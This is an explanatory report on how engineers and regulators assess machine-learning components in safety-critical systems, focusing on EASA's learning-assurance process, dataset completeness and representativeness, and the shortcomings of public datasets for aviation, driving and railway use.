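# Access to industrial datasets for assessing the safety of machine learning in critical systems

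## What does it take to certify a learned component?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, car brakes, insulin pumps and the protection equipment of a power grid. Engineers are now adding learned components to such systems. The behaviour of a learned component comes from fitting a mathematical model to data, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Before anyone relies on such a component, someone has to show that it is safe enough, which requires data from the conditions in which it will operate. The companies that build and operate the equipment hold much of that data, and outside researchers who want to assess the safety of machine learning often cannot get it.

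One example is a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, has studied such a system with the Swiss company Daedalean. Typically, the camera films the view ahead, a neural network estimates where the corners of the runway lie in each picture, and ordinary software calculates the aircraft's position from those corners. The network is the learned component. Its developers could not write rules for every way a runway can look (wet, at dusk, half under snow, with a road running parallel to it), so they collect pictures, mark the runway in each one, and let a training algorithm adjust the network until its estimates match the marks.

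Certification is written assurance by a third party, such as the aviation authority for aircraft, that a product or process meets specified requirements. Developers in many industries present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This argument needs limits, which engineers express for learned components as the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has to work, such as weather, light, place and speed. The camera's ODD might include daylight approaches to paved runways in good visibility and exclude night, fog and grass strips. Good results on sunny pictures support a claim about sunny approaches but provide very little evidence about other conditions.

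### Why the existing software standards do not fit

Aircraft software normally follows DO-178C, a standard that aviation authorities accept as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Developers break the function down into written requirements, refine them, write the code, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. Developers must justify or remove any code that no requirement accounts for. The amount of work depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from E, where failure has no effect on safety, to A, where failure could be catastrophic. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, also relies on tracing code to requirements and has its own scale of levels.

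Applied to the runway camera, this method produces paperwork but little assurance. The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive: it multiplies numbers, adds them up and passes the result on. A single picture exercises nearly all of it, so the coverage measurement comes out just as high for a network that finds no runways at all. The behaviour sits in the network's weights, often millions of numbers that the training algorithm has set, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. ISO 26262 has a further gap, since it deals with hazards from malfunctions. A network that misses a runway in haze contains no broken part and no coding mistake. (Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for functions that fall short without malfunctioning.)

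*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is an early and still useful account of the problem. The white paper came out of DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, and its contributors included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway company SNCF. It names two basic differences from conventional software: learning algorithms are stochastic rather than essentially deterministic, and data rather than instructions determines what a learned component does. From these differences it derives seven main challenges: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability.

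The white paper also contains a breakdown of error that explains why data weighs so heavily. Suppose that some ideal function *f* maps every possible picture to the correct runway corners. Developers choose a family of functions, for instance all networks of a certain shape, and training picks one member of it. The result can differ from *f* for three reasons:

- The family may contain nothing close to *f* (approximation error).
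- The training set is only a sample of all possible pictures, so the function that fits it best may differ from the best function in the family (estimation error).
- The training algorithm may stop before it reaches the best fit (optimisation error).

A larger network or a longer training run can reduce approximation and optimisation errors. For a given family of networks, the main remedy for estimation error is more data, or data that covers the ODD better.

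*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the aviation standard they are drafting, keeps conventional standards for the aircraft, the system and all the ordinary hardware and software around the model. The drafters even treat a trained model, once deployed, as software that is either correct or incorrect. The conventional standards fall short between the requirements and the finished model, where designers used to produce a design that other people could read and audit.

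### The W-shaped process, step by step

EASA addresses this gap with "learning assurance", the planned and systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new inputs, and remain robust. EASA set out the details in a concept paper on machine learning applications and published Issue 02 in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance in anticipation of rules.

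Engineers usually draw the development of safety-critical systems as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right arm runs back up through testing, with each level checked against its counterpart on the left. EASA and Daedalean extended the V into a W in a joint project in 2020, and Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) reproduces the full sequence. For the runway camera, the steps would be as follows.

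1. *Requirements.* The developer writes down what the aircraft needs from the camera, including its accuracy, its reliability and its behaviour when it cannot see. The developer then describes the ODD parameter by parameter, with a range for each. Some parameters belong to the flight, such as distance and weather. Others belong to the sensor, such as contrast or the blur that vibration causes. No data enters yet, but the developer specifies here what data the project will need and of what quality.

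2. *Data management.* Most of the data enters at this step. The developer collects pictures from across the ODD, labels and cleans them, and divides them into a training set, a validation set and a held-out test set, meaning labelled data that serves only to measure performance. For safety-related uses the test set may not share a single data point with the other two. The pictures can come from the developer's own flights, from open sources, or from another company under contract.

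3. *Learning process management.* Before training, the developer fixes the type of network, the training algorithm, the error measure and the acceptable levels of performance and stability. EASA rules out components that go on learning in service.

4. *Model training.* The training set shapes the weights. The validation set lets the developer compare versions and adjust settings, usually over many rounds.

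5. *Learning process verification.* The held-out test set comes into use. The developer measures performance on it and also tries difficult cases: snow and fog within the ODD, out-of-distribution inputs (pictures unlike those in training), and adversarial inputs, which someone has constructed to make the network fail.

6. *Model implementation.* The developer converts the network to run on the aircraft's own computer. That machine may have little memory or processing power, and the developer may have to prune connections or store the weights with fewer digits. Such changes can alter the network's answers.

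7. *Inference model verification and integration.* The developer runs the converted network on the test set again, because the results from step 5 belong to a network that will never fly. This second descent and climb turns the V into a W.

8. *Independent data and learning verification.* People who did not do the work check that the developer handled the datasets and the training properly throughout.

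9. *Requirements verification.* Conventional engineering resumes. The developer checks the learned component against its requirements, and then the whole landing system against its own.

In practice, developers repeat parts of this sequence, which increases the amount of data they need. If the camera does badly in step 5, the developer may go back and add pictures or change the training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, because the developer has now used it to improve the network, and a new independent set may be necessary. After approval, the system also has to record data in operation so that the developer can monitor its performance and investigators can reconstruct an incident. A single delivery of pictures at the start of the project will therefore rarely be enough for a developer, or for an outside assessor who wants to repeat the work.

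It is less certain how far the W-shaped process can support certification. Christensen (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, notes that engineers have already used the process outside aviation, but that it has been criticised and that the version available at the time covered only supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Describing the ODD in step 1 also requires considerable judgement. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, defined a more detailed ODD for a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks than others had defined for the same use. Competent engineers can therefore describe the same task differently, and because the ODD determines which data the developer must collect, they would also ask for different datasets.

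EASA will at first accept supervised learning in aircraft only at assurance level C or below, because it has little operational experience and methods for meeting some of the harder objectives do not exist yet. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard sets the same limit for aircraft, but for air traffic control software it goes one level higher than EASA does. A runway camera that advises a pilot who can see the ground might well fall within the level C limit, but one that lands an airliner in fog with nobody able to take over almost certainly would not, because its failure could be catastrophic.

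### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No aviation authority in Europe has yet adopted final rules written for learned components. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had not yet responded to them as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

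EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. This answers part of the complaint about supervised learning, though so far only in proposed guidance.

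EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements that an authority writes for a particular design when existing rules do not cover it. A company with a runway camera can therefore seek approval now, but it negotiates much of the evidence case by case.

The aerospace industry's standard for AI is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aerospace, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee's document is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. A first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. That August, the two organizations were aiming to publish in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

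Carmakers are somewhat further along. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance for learned components, including their data. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional form that ISO can later turn into a full standard.

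Above the sector rules stands the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, with requirements for "high-risk" systems that include quality criteria for training, validation and test data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements, largely because the technical standards that companies would need to show compliance were not ready. The new dates depend on where the law places a system:

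| Learned component in | Route under the AI Act | High-risk requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids and other critical infrastructure | Directly, as a stand-alone high-risk use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Medical devices that need third-party assessment | Directly, as part of a regulated product (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
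| Aircraft, cars and trains | Through each sector's own legislation (Annex I, Section B) | No direct date; depends on the sector's rules |

The runway camera falls in the last row. Most of the AI Act will never apply to it directly, but the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account whenever it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to translate those requirements into aviation rules. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets, and ask themselves what documents, test evidence and audit access they need. EASA does not specify how much of the evidence an authority should review directly and how much it should pass to independent assessors.

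## Why are public datasets not enough?

Researchers who cannot get a company's data usually turn to datasets that anyone can download. These public datasets cost little or nothing, most come with labels, and laboratories can compare their results on the same examples. The complaint that they reveal little about safety-critical systems comes largely from *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review, which is a survey that follows fixed rules for finding and selecting papers. The team searched seven academic databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020, combining terms for machine learning, safety or certification, and transport, and got 13,464 results, most of them from Google Scholar. They removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and had two reviewers score each remaining paper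 for quality, which left 217 papers.

Most of the datasets in these papers' experiments were MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. MNIST contains black-and-white handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles of 32 by 32 pixels, and ImageNet contains millions of larger photographs in thousands of categories. Only about a fifth of the datasets were directly related to aviation or driving. For aviation, researchers mostly used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones rather than a collection of recordings. No driving dataset was as widely used.

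Of the 217 papers that Tambon and colleagues reviewed, universities alone wrote roughly 60%, and universities and companies together wrote about 32%. Only 14 proposed a direct certification technique, meaning a framework for certifying a whole learned component instead of a method for one property such as robustness, and those 14 contained hardly any practical case studies. Tambon and colleagues concluded that the field needs more practical datasets and that industrial partnerships could supply them. They could be expected to recommend such partnerships, since they worked with Thales Canada, Bell Textron, CAE and Bombardier within DEEL, the programme behind the 2021 white paper on certification. The counts do not depend on the recommendation, and the team published the data behind them.

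The review covers only transport, so it provides no evidence about medical devices or power grids. It also includes general techniques that might help certification indirectly. Researchers naturally test these on general images, so a stricter selection might have produced a higher share of aviation and driving data. Its most important limitation is that the search ended in September 2020, before most of the large driving datasets now available were released.

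### What small pictures leave out

A method for detecting when a neural network is about to make a mistake may work well on CIFAR, but it is unclear how well it would work on images from the runway camera.

A CIFAR picture contains 3,072 numbers, while a frame from an aircraft camera may contain millions. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from 5 kilometres away, fills about half a degree of the view, or about 30 pixels in a picture 4,000 pixels across taken with a 60-degree lens. If the team shrank that picture to CIFAR's size, the runway would be about a quarter of a pixel wide and would effectively disappear. The tasks also differ. A CIFAR network chooses among 10 or 100 categories, while the runway network estimates the position of corners, so a method that relies on category scores may not apply to it.

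A good average score on CIFAR also gives no information about rare, dangerous conditions. The average counts every mistake equally, but a landing system's worst mistakes may cluster in a few situations, such as a low sun over wet asphalt. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) reports a pedestrian detection experiment in which choosing test pictures by risk instead of at random raised the discovery rate of critical failures from 34.0% to 98.5%. This method only works if the dataset contains pictures of the dangerous situations, and CIFAR contains no landings.

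Sensor faults are another gap in public datasets. In service, rain collects on a lens, vibration blurs the picture and connections drop frames. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) describes similar problems: vibration readings that vary with the roughness of wheel and rail, current measurements that suffer interference from power electronics, and wireless data with missing or corrupted stretches. Researchers can add random noise to a CIFAR picture, but without recordings from the real equipment they have to guess how a failing sensor behaves.

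Finally, MNIST and CIFAR have no stated operating conditions. Their creators did not set out to cover a range of weather, distance and light, so a score on them cannot support a claim about any operational design domain (ODD). This is a particular problem for methods that detect out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers often train a network on MNIST's digits and check whether the detector rejects pictures from another dataset, notMNIST. As Tambon and colleagues point out, this helps to compare detectors but cannot guarantee safety in operation, because the second dataset may not represent everything unfamiliar that the network could meet. The runway camera is more likely to meet inputs that resemble its training data, such as a closed runway with a large cross painted on it. Outside image analysis, researchers still need standard datasets even to compare detectors, according to *Out-of-Distribution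 Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

Results from even a realistic test may not carry over to slightly different conditions. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone controller, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track a little, human champions easily outperformed the controller.

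Experiments on small images are still useful because they are quick and cheap, and Tambon and colleagues accept them as a way to introduce new ideas. But an experiment on CIFAR alone is not enough evidence for a method that someone wants to use in an aircraft.

### What has changed since 2020

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a network's output stays within set limits. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists the 25 benchmarks scored in the field's yearly competition. They still include ACAS Xu, a version of CIFAR and a reduced version of ImageNet. Newer ones concern the remaining life of aircraft parts, the flow of power through a grid and the steering of an aircraft on a taxiway. ACAS Xu takes 5 numbers as input, while a benchmark from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft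 equipment maker, takes 1.2 million.

However, the competing teams vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the 1.2-million-number benchmark and the power-grid one each got less than half the votes. The organisers scored both in a secondary track, while ACAS Xu and the small-picture benchmarks stayed in the main one. The taxiing benchmark was also in the main track, but its network takes only four numbers as input, and a generative model produces the camera picture from them. Verification researchers therefore have more realistic problems than in 2020, but the most demanding ones are still outside the main track.

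Driving has changed more, because researchers now have many public recordings of real roads. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm examined three of the best known: KITTI, from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany; nuScenes, from Boston and Singapore; and the Waymo Open Dataset, from several American cities. They looked for evidence of the nine dataset properties defined in ISO/PAS 8800, the standard on AI in road vehicles. They scored a property as explicit only if the dataset's publication documented a specific mechanism or record matching the standard's definition.

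| Property | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, integrity, traceability, verifiability | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Accuracy, completeness, representativeness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Independence (no leakage between training and test data) | Partial | None | None |
| Temporality (attention to ageing and updates) | None | Partial | Partial |

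The pattern makes sense because the datasets' creators wanted other researchers to be able to reproduce and compare results, which requires calibrated sensors, clear file formats and shared evaluation code. A safety case also requires evidence of how many labels are wrong and whether the pictures cover the ODD in realistic proportions, and the documentation contains little about either. Abbaspour and colleagues scored only published documents and did not judge whether any dataset complies with the standard. Waymo may well have better internal records, but an outside assessor has to work from the published ones.

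Railways are further behind. Bouketta and colleagues, one of whom works for the train manufacturer Alstom, reviewed 68 studies that use deep learning to detect faults and other anomalies, and identified 32 datasets. They distinguish fully public datasets, partly public ones that the owner shares on request, and restricted ones that belong to railway operators or industrial partners. Their text describes fewer than a third of the datasets as fully public, but their tables mark 13 as public and 19 as restricted, with no partly public group, so some of the 13 may be available only on request.

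Public datasets cover trains less well than infrastructure. In the tables, 10 of the 17 datasets on track and other infrastructure are public, compared with 3 of the 12 on trains, and all the datasets specifically about doors or brakes are restricted. This is probably because an outsider can sometimes photograph a rail but cannot record the current in a door motor without the operator's help. Public datasets are also less likely to have complete labels (6 of 13, compared with 15 of the 19 restricted ones). Without labels, a researcher cannot use a recording as a held-out test set.

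Bouketta and colleagues add that several of the 32 datasets lack basic documentation, such as their exact size or how the data was collected. They also say that models which do well on laboratory or simulated data often do worse in service. Their survey covers only datasets that appeared in the selected studies, so it is not a full inventory of railway data.

### How far very large driving datasets help

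An obvious argument for relying on public driving datasets is that they have become very large. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) lists 6 hours of video for KITTI, 5.6 for nuScenes and 11.3 for the Waymo Open Dataset. The chipmaker NVIDIA now offers 1,727 hours from 25 countries under a licence. The CROWD dataset indexes 36,204 hours of dashcam video on YouTube, from 238 countries and territories. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes a collection from 28 countries that its owner, NATIX, is releasing in stages, starting with 100 hours.

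Researchers who want realistic road pictures no longer have to rely on CIFAR, but companies still have far more data. At an average of 30 miles an hour, CROWD would cover about 1.1 million miles. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Waymo was drawing on more than 100 million autonomous miles and Tesla on more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, though the companies may not have stored video of every mile. For a safety assessment, the number of hours matters less than what the recordings cover, whether the component has already trained on them, and which sensors made them.

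A dataset's coverage is hard to establish if nobody has documented it. The CROWD dataset has hand-made labels for day or night and type of vehicle on each stretch of video, but software labelled the pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and Alam and colleagues warn against treating its output as validated ground truth. The dataset also deliberately excludes crashes and their aftermath, because it is meant to show ordinary driving. That is sensible for studying everyday traffic, but it removes some of the moments that a safety assessor most needs to see.

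CROWD is typical in this respect. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) found that driving datasets rarely record exact environmental conditions and at best give a general indication of them. Researchers can estimate the weather afterwards from a recording's time and place, but the estimate comes from a meteorological model and may not match the conditions in the footage. NVIDIA's dataset had no object labels when Kroth and colleagues compared it with others. Until someone adds them, researchers cannot use it to measure how often a component misses a pedestrian.

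Even in a carefully made dataset, the test data may not be independent of the training data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, as used for systems that map the road from camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data. In nuScenes, 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%. A system could therefore score well by memorising the streets in its training data. When the researchers separated the data by location, some systems lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

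nuScenes divides its recordings by time, which works for detecting moving objects because the same car is unlikely to be in the same place later. The division failed when researchers used the dataset for a different task. The runway camera has an equivalent problem if its training and test pictures show the same airports, because the test then reveals little about how the network will perform at other airports. Anyone can also train on public data, so an assessor who tests a company's component on nuScenes has to take the company's word that the component was not trained on the test pictures.

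The recordings also have to match the sensors on the vehicle. Kroth and colleagues note that most public datasets come from passenger cars. Trucks and trams can carry their sensors higher, and a network trained on recordings from a car may perform worse at that height. Low bridges and overhanging branches, which are hazards for trucks, are also largely absent from current datasets. *TruckDrive* (2026) fills part of this gap with 3,828 sequences recorded for heavy vehicles, mostly on highways.

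Even carmakers with access to the large public datasets record their own data. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving model that Xiaomi trained on three public datasets, including nuScenes and NVIDIA's, and on recordings that came mainly from its own fleet. Each of these recordings has data from 11 synchronised cameras and a lidar. NVIDIA's dataset has seven cameras, and only about half of its clips include radar. Kroth and colleagues could not find a large public dataset for city buses.

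## What must a dataset show before a safety argument can rest on it?

A company that records its own data still has to show that the recordings support the claim in its safety case. If the claim is that the runway camera finds the runway corners throughout its ODD, the company needs pictures from every part of the ODD, with accurate labels and a known history. It also has to keep some of those pictures out of training for the final test.

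### From operating conditions to a list of pictures

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole landing system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component inside it. The developer carries the parameters of the operational domain over into the ODD and can narrow their ranges. For example, the landing system may have to work in light rain, while the developer restricts the network to dry weather because it does not perform well enough in rain. In exceptional cases, the developer may widen a range if this improves the network. For Daedalean's camera, EASA lists altitude, glide slope (the angle of descent), lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and adds brightness and contrast for the camera itself.

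The ranges also depend on each other. On a three-degree approach, an aircraft is about 260 metres above the runway at a distance of 5 kilometres, and about 50 metres above it at 1 kilometre. An aircraft on approach should not be 260 metres up at 1 kilometre, so the developer can leave that combination out. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the learned component then review the parameters, ranges and dependencies.

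The developer decides which combinations of parameter values need pictures, and how many. In one method EASA describes, the developer divides each parameter into bands, treats every combination of bands as a cell, and counts the pictures in each cell. Eight parameters with five bands each give 390,625 cells, and 300 pictures per cell would mean about 117 million pictures, so in practice the developer has to judge which parameters affect each other. Sun height and a wet surface probably do, because a low sun reflects off water, but lateral deviation and time of day probably do not.

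The table below uses invented numbers for six combinations. The developer requires at least 300 pictures of each combination, and each combination's share of the dataset must be within two percentage points of its share of real landings. One team took 10,000 pictures on ordinary flights. Another planned its flights to cover the combinations evenly.

| Runway surface and light | Share of real landings | Pictures from ordinary flights | Pictures from planned flights |
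|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, high sun | 45% | 4,600 | 1,700 |
| Dry, overcast | 25% | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| Dry, low sun | 10% | 950 | 1,650 |
| Wet, overcast | 14% | 1,350 | 1,650 |
| Wet, high sun | 5% | 510 | 1,650 |
| Wet, low sun | 1% | 90 | 1,650 |

The ordinary flights meet the requirement on shares in every row, but they produced only 90 pictures of a wet runway in low sun. The planned flights produced enough pictures for every row, but they don't meet the requirement on shares in any row.

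### Completeness and representativeness

EASA calls a dataset complete if it covers the whole ODD well enough to meet the developer's data requirements. A dataset is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs the component will receive in operation. In the example, the dataset from the ordinary flights is representative but incomplete, and the one from the planned flights is complete but unrepresentative.

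The difference affects what a test result means. Suppose the network fails on 20% of pictures of a wet runway in low sun and on 1% of all others. Its failure rate over real landings would be about 1.2%. The ordinary flights would give almost exactly that figure, but they would provide only 90 pictures for estimating the failure rate in the most dangerous conditions. The planned flights would measure the failure rate in those conditions well but give a misleading overall rate of 4.1%.

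The developer can correct the second problem by calculating the failure rate for each row and weighting it by the share of real landings, which gives 1.2% again. Weighting cannot fill an empty row, however. In this example, the cheapest solution is to add 210 pictures of wet runways in low sun to the ordinary flights, after which the dataset meets both requirements. Waiting for those pictures to turn up by chance would take about 21,000 more, so the team would have to plan flights for them. (Whether 300 pictures per row is enough depends on the failure rate that the developer wants to demonstrate.)

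A dataset that passes a check on shares also needs a check on coverage. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a dataset with no wet, low-sun pictures would pass the check on shares, because that combination makes up only 1% of landings.

Weighting conditions by how often they occur requires reliable information about their frequency, and EASA describes obtaining it as one of the main difficulties in assessing completeness. An airline could work out these frequencies from its flight records and weather reports, but an outside researcher usually has neither the records nor a way to check the airline's figures.

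For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard tests for comparing two distributions, such as the chi-square test. It warns that these may be too shallow for pictures, because nobody can list every background to a runway. One alternative is a separate function that estimates how likely it is that a set of pictures came from the ODD. The developer has to show that this function accepts suitable pictures and rejects others, but does not need to label any runway corners to do so. EASA also wants developers to set the criteria for choosing a technique in advance, so that they do not pick whichever one makes the dataset look good.

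### Labels, history and independence

EASA's data-management objectives run from DM-01, on collecting the data, to DM-07, which requires the developer to verify the data throughout. The developer has to verify other properties of the data as well as its coverage.

*Accuracy of labels.* In the earlier example, a runway 5 kilometres away was about 30 pixels wide. If the people marking its corners consistently drew it 32 pixels wide, the network would learn to do the same, and software that judged distance from the width alone would place the aircraft about 300 metres too close. Daedalean had several independent people label and validate the data, compared the labels with other data sources, and inspected them under ISO 2859-1, a standard for accepting or rejecting a batch based on a sample.

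Errors in the accompanying records can be harder to find. If someone enters a distance of 3 nautical miles as 3 kilometres, the value is still within the permitted range, so a range check will not catch it. EASA calls such a value an inlier. The error would also put the picture in the wrong row of a coverage table.

The data must be traceable, meaning that the developer must be able to follow each item back to its source and repeat every operation performed on it. Daedalean's team converted the raw pictures to a standard colour format, removed irrelevant parts and sometimes adjusted the brightness, and recorded each change. If the data comes from another company or an open source, EASA lets the developer treat a later stage as the origin, provided the developer explains how the supplier handled the data before that point. This makes purchased data easier to use, but an assessor may then have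 to rely on the supplier's description of the earliest steps.

EASA defines independent datasets as ones that share no pictures and have a degree of statistical independence from each other. Three hundred frames from one landing contain much less information than one frame from each of 300 landings. Different groups created Daedalean's training and test data, and the developers had no access to the test set. The data were also divided by runway so that the test set would include some runways that were not in the training data. The test set could still include familiar runways, so an assessor would want separate results for the new ones. EASA expects to relax the independence requirement for less critical uses, where a small overlap might be acceptable.

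EASA acknowledges that the studies of Daedalean's system did not explicitly set out the full data requirements, which would be central to a real assessment. The camera therefore illustrates the method well, but no developer has yet used it to show what a finished set of requirements would look like.

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine similar properties for cars. Temporality, for example, corresponds to what EASA calls timeliness, which means confidence that the data will still apply when the component is in use. A picture of a runway taken before resurfacing may lack this property even if its labels are perfect.

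Article 10 of the AI Act makes comparable requirements law for high-risk systems. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety or their fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place this examination alongside the agency's ethics-based assessment. For a safety engineer, though, a shortage of images of wet runways in low sun is also a bias that can affect people's safety. Article 10 sets no minimum number of images or permitted error rate, so developers and assessors still have to agree on figures for each product.

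### A specification for railway signals

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers at SNCF, Safran, Thales and Continental worked through this problem for a system that reads light signals from a moving train. The learned component receives a colour picture and a box around the signal, and estimates the signal's state, which drivers currently do by eye. Railway engineers assign signalling to safety integrity level 4, the most demanding on their scale and roughly equivalent to level A in aviation. The railway software standard the team examined mentioned AI only briefly, and only for the least demanding level.

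The team proposed three documents:

- The *dataset definition standard* contains about 50 general recommendations for any learned component. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues published it separately as *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021).
- The *dataset requirement specification* turns those recommendations and the system's own requirements into requirements for one dataset.
- The *dataset verification plan* gives a procedure for checking each requirement, by program where possible and otherwise by hand.

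Three specialists share the work, one in railways, one in cameras and recording equipment, and one in machine learning. Picard and colleagues consider it bad practice to build such a dataset from off-the-shelf data or with an off-the-shelf recording system. They recommend using recording equipment as similar as possible to what the train will carry.

Finding the parameters was the hardest step. The system requirements might include working day and night, which implies a range of light levels, but they omit most of the things that can change a picture. Drivers know from experience that speed and changes in contrast make signals harder to read. Other factors, such as temperature, do not affect how a driver reads a signal but may affect a learned component. To avoid relying on experience alone, the team traced the light from its source to the sensor and examined everything that could affect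 it on the way. This added camera vibration, rain and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the picture. The method is systematic, but it cannot determine which parameters matter to a particular network, since the developer may not have chosen the network yet. Picard and colleagues therefore suggest refining the specification and the component together.

Their worked example of verification concerns the height of the sun, which changes shadows and can cause lens flare. A program calculates the sun's elevation from the time and GPS position of each picture and counts the pictures in each elevation band. It compares the counts with the distribution in the specification and rejects the dataset if the error in any band exceeds 10%. The check only works if the camera recorded the time and position, so the team wants the verification plan finished before anyone collects data. If a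 company removes times and locations from an existing dataset before sharing it, to protect privacy or trade secrets, the recipient can't run the check.

Two further recommendations concern video and rare signals. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so the developer must not split them between the training and test sets. Signal states should appear in the same proportions as in service, but the developer may justify an exception, for instance to make the component err on the side of safety.

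Picard and colleagues explain the procedure in detail but do not report how a full dataset scored against it. A small team later built a dataset of French railway signals, described in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023). It contains 1,395 pictures from 25 railway lines, taken from existing video with its creators' permission and labelled by hand. The team avoided raw video sequences so that the pictures would be independent. They expect a usable system to work wherever a human driver can, including at night, in rain and when leaves partly cover the signal, and they call their coverage of such conditions "far from exhaustive". The dataset averages 56 pictures per line. Splitting those evenly across three light levels and four kinds of weather would leave fewer than five per combination.

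Pooling data between countries would not help much with signals. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that most national networks have their own mix of signals, so each needs its own dataset. Public signal datasets exist for France and Germany, according to *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026). The French one, FRSign, required cooperation with the national railway operator. RAIL-BENCH reports only one known public railway dataset with vegetation labels, RailSem19. With any other dataset, an assessor would have to label the vegetation before counting the signals behind it.

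### MLEAP's attempt to measure completeness

EASA's objectives specify what to verify but leave developers largely free to choose the method. To find out which methods work, EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP), which ran for two years until May 2024 with European Union funding. The contractors were Airbus Protect, an Airbus subsidiary; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, which makes tools for checking neural networks. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, summarises the results.

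The project had three use cases:

| Use case | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | Recordings with transcripts, in several accents including French and Chinese | Word error rate of 10% |
| Finding damage on aircraft in service | Pictures of the aircraft's surface, with dents and lightning strikes | 95% accuracy |
| Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Tables that give the correct advice for each situation | A network that reproduces the tables completely |

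The ACAS Xu case is unusual because the tables already define the correct answer for a finite list of inputs, so a developer can check every entry. Nobody can list every possible picture of a dent or every way a controller might pronounce an instruction over a noisy radio.

Galibert and colleagues began with the factors that influence completeness and representativeness. They found more than 15 and divided them into technical requirements that shape the ODD, steps in the development process, and other aspects of data quality. They then reviewed more than 80 references and selected the methods that seemed applicable. EASA's guidance, which drew on the project's interim report, describes four of them:

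- *Principal component analysis* compresses each item to two or three numbers and plots the result. Empty areas or dense clusters may indicate missing or excessive data.
- *Graph-based analysis* follows combinations of features through a tree to find patterns that account for a large share of the data. It suits data with few parameters.
- *Entropy-based analysis* measures the complexity of the samples, and may reveal complex regions that the dataset does not cover well enough.
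- *Sample-wise similarity analysis* compares two datasets, such as the training and test sets.

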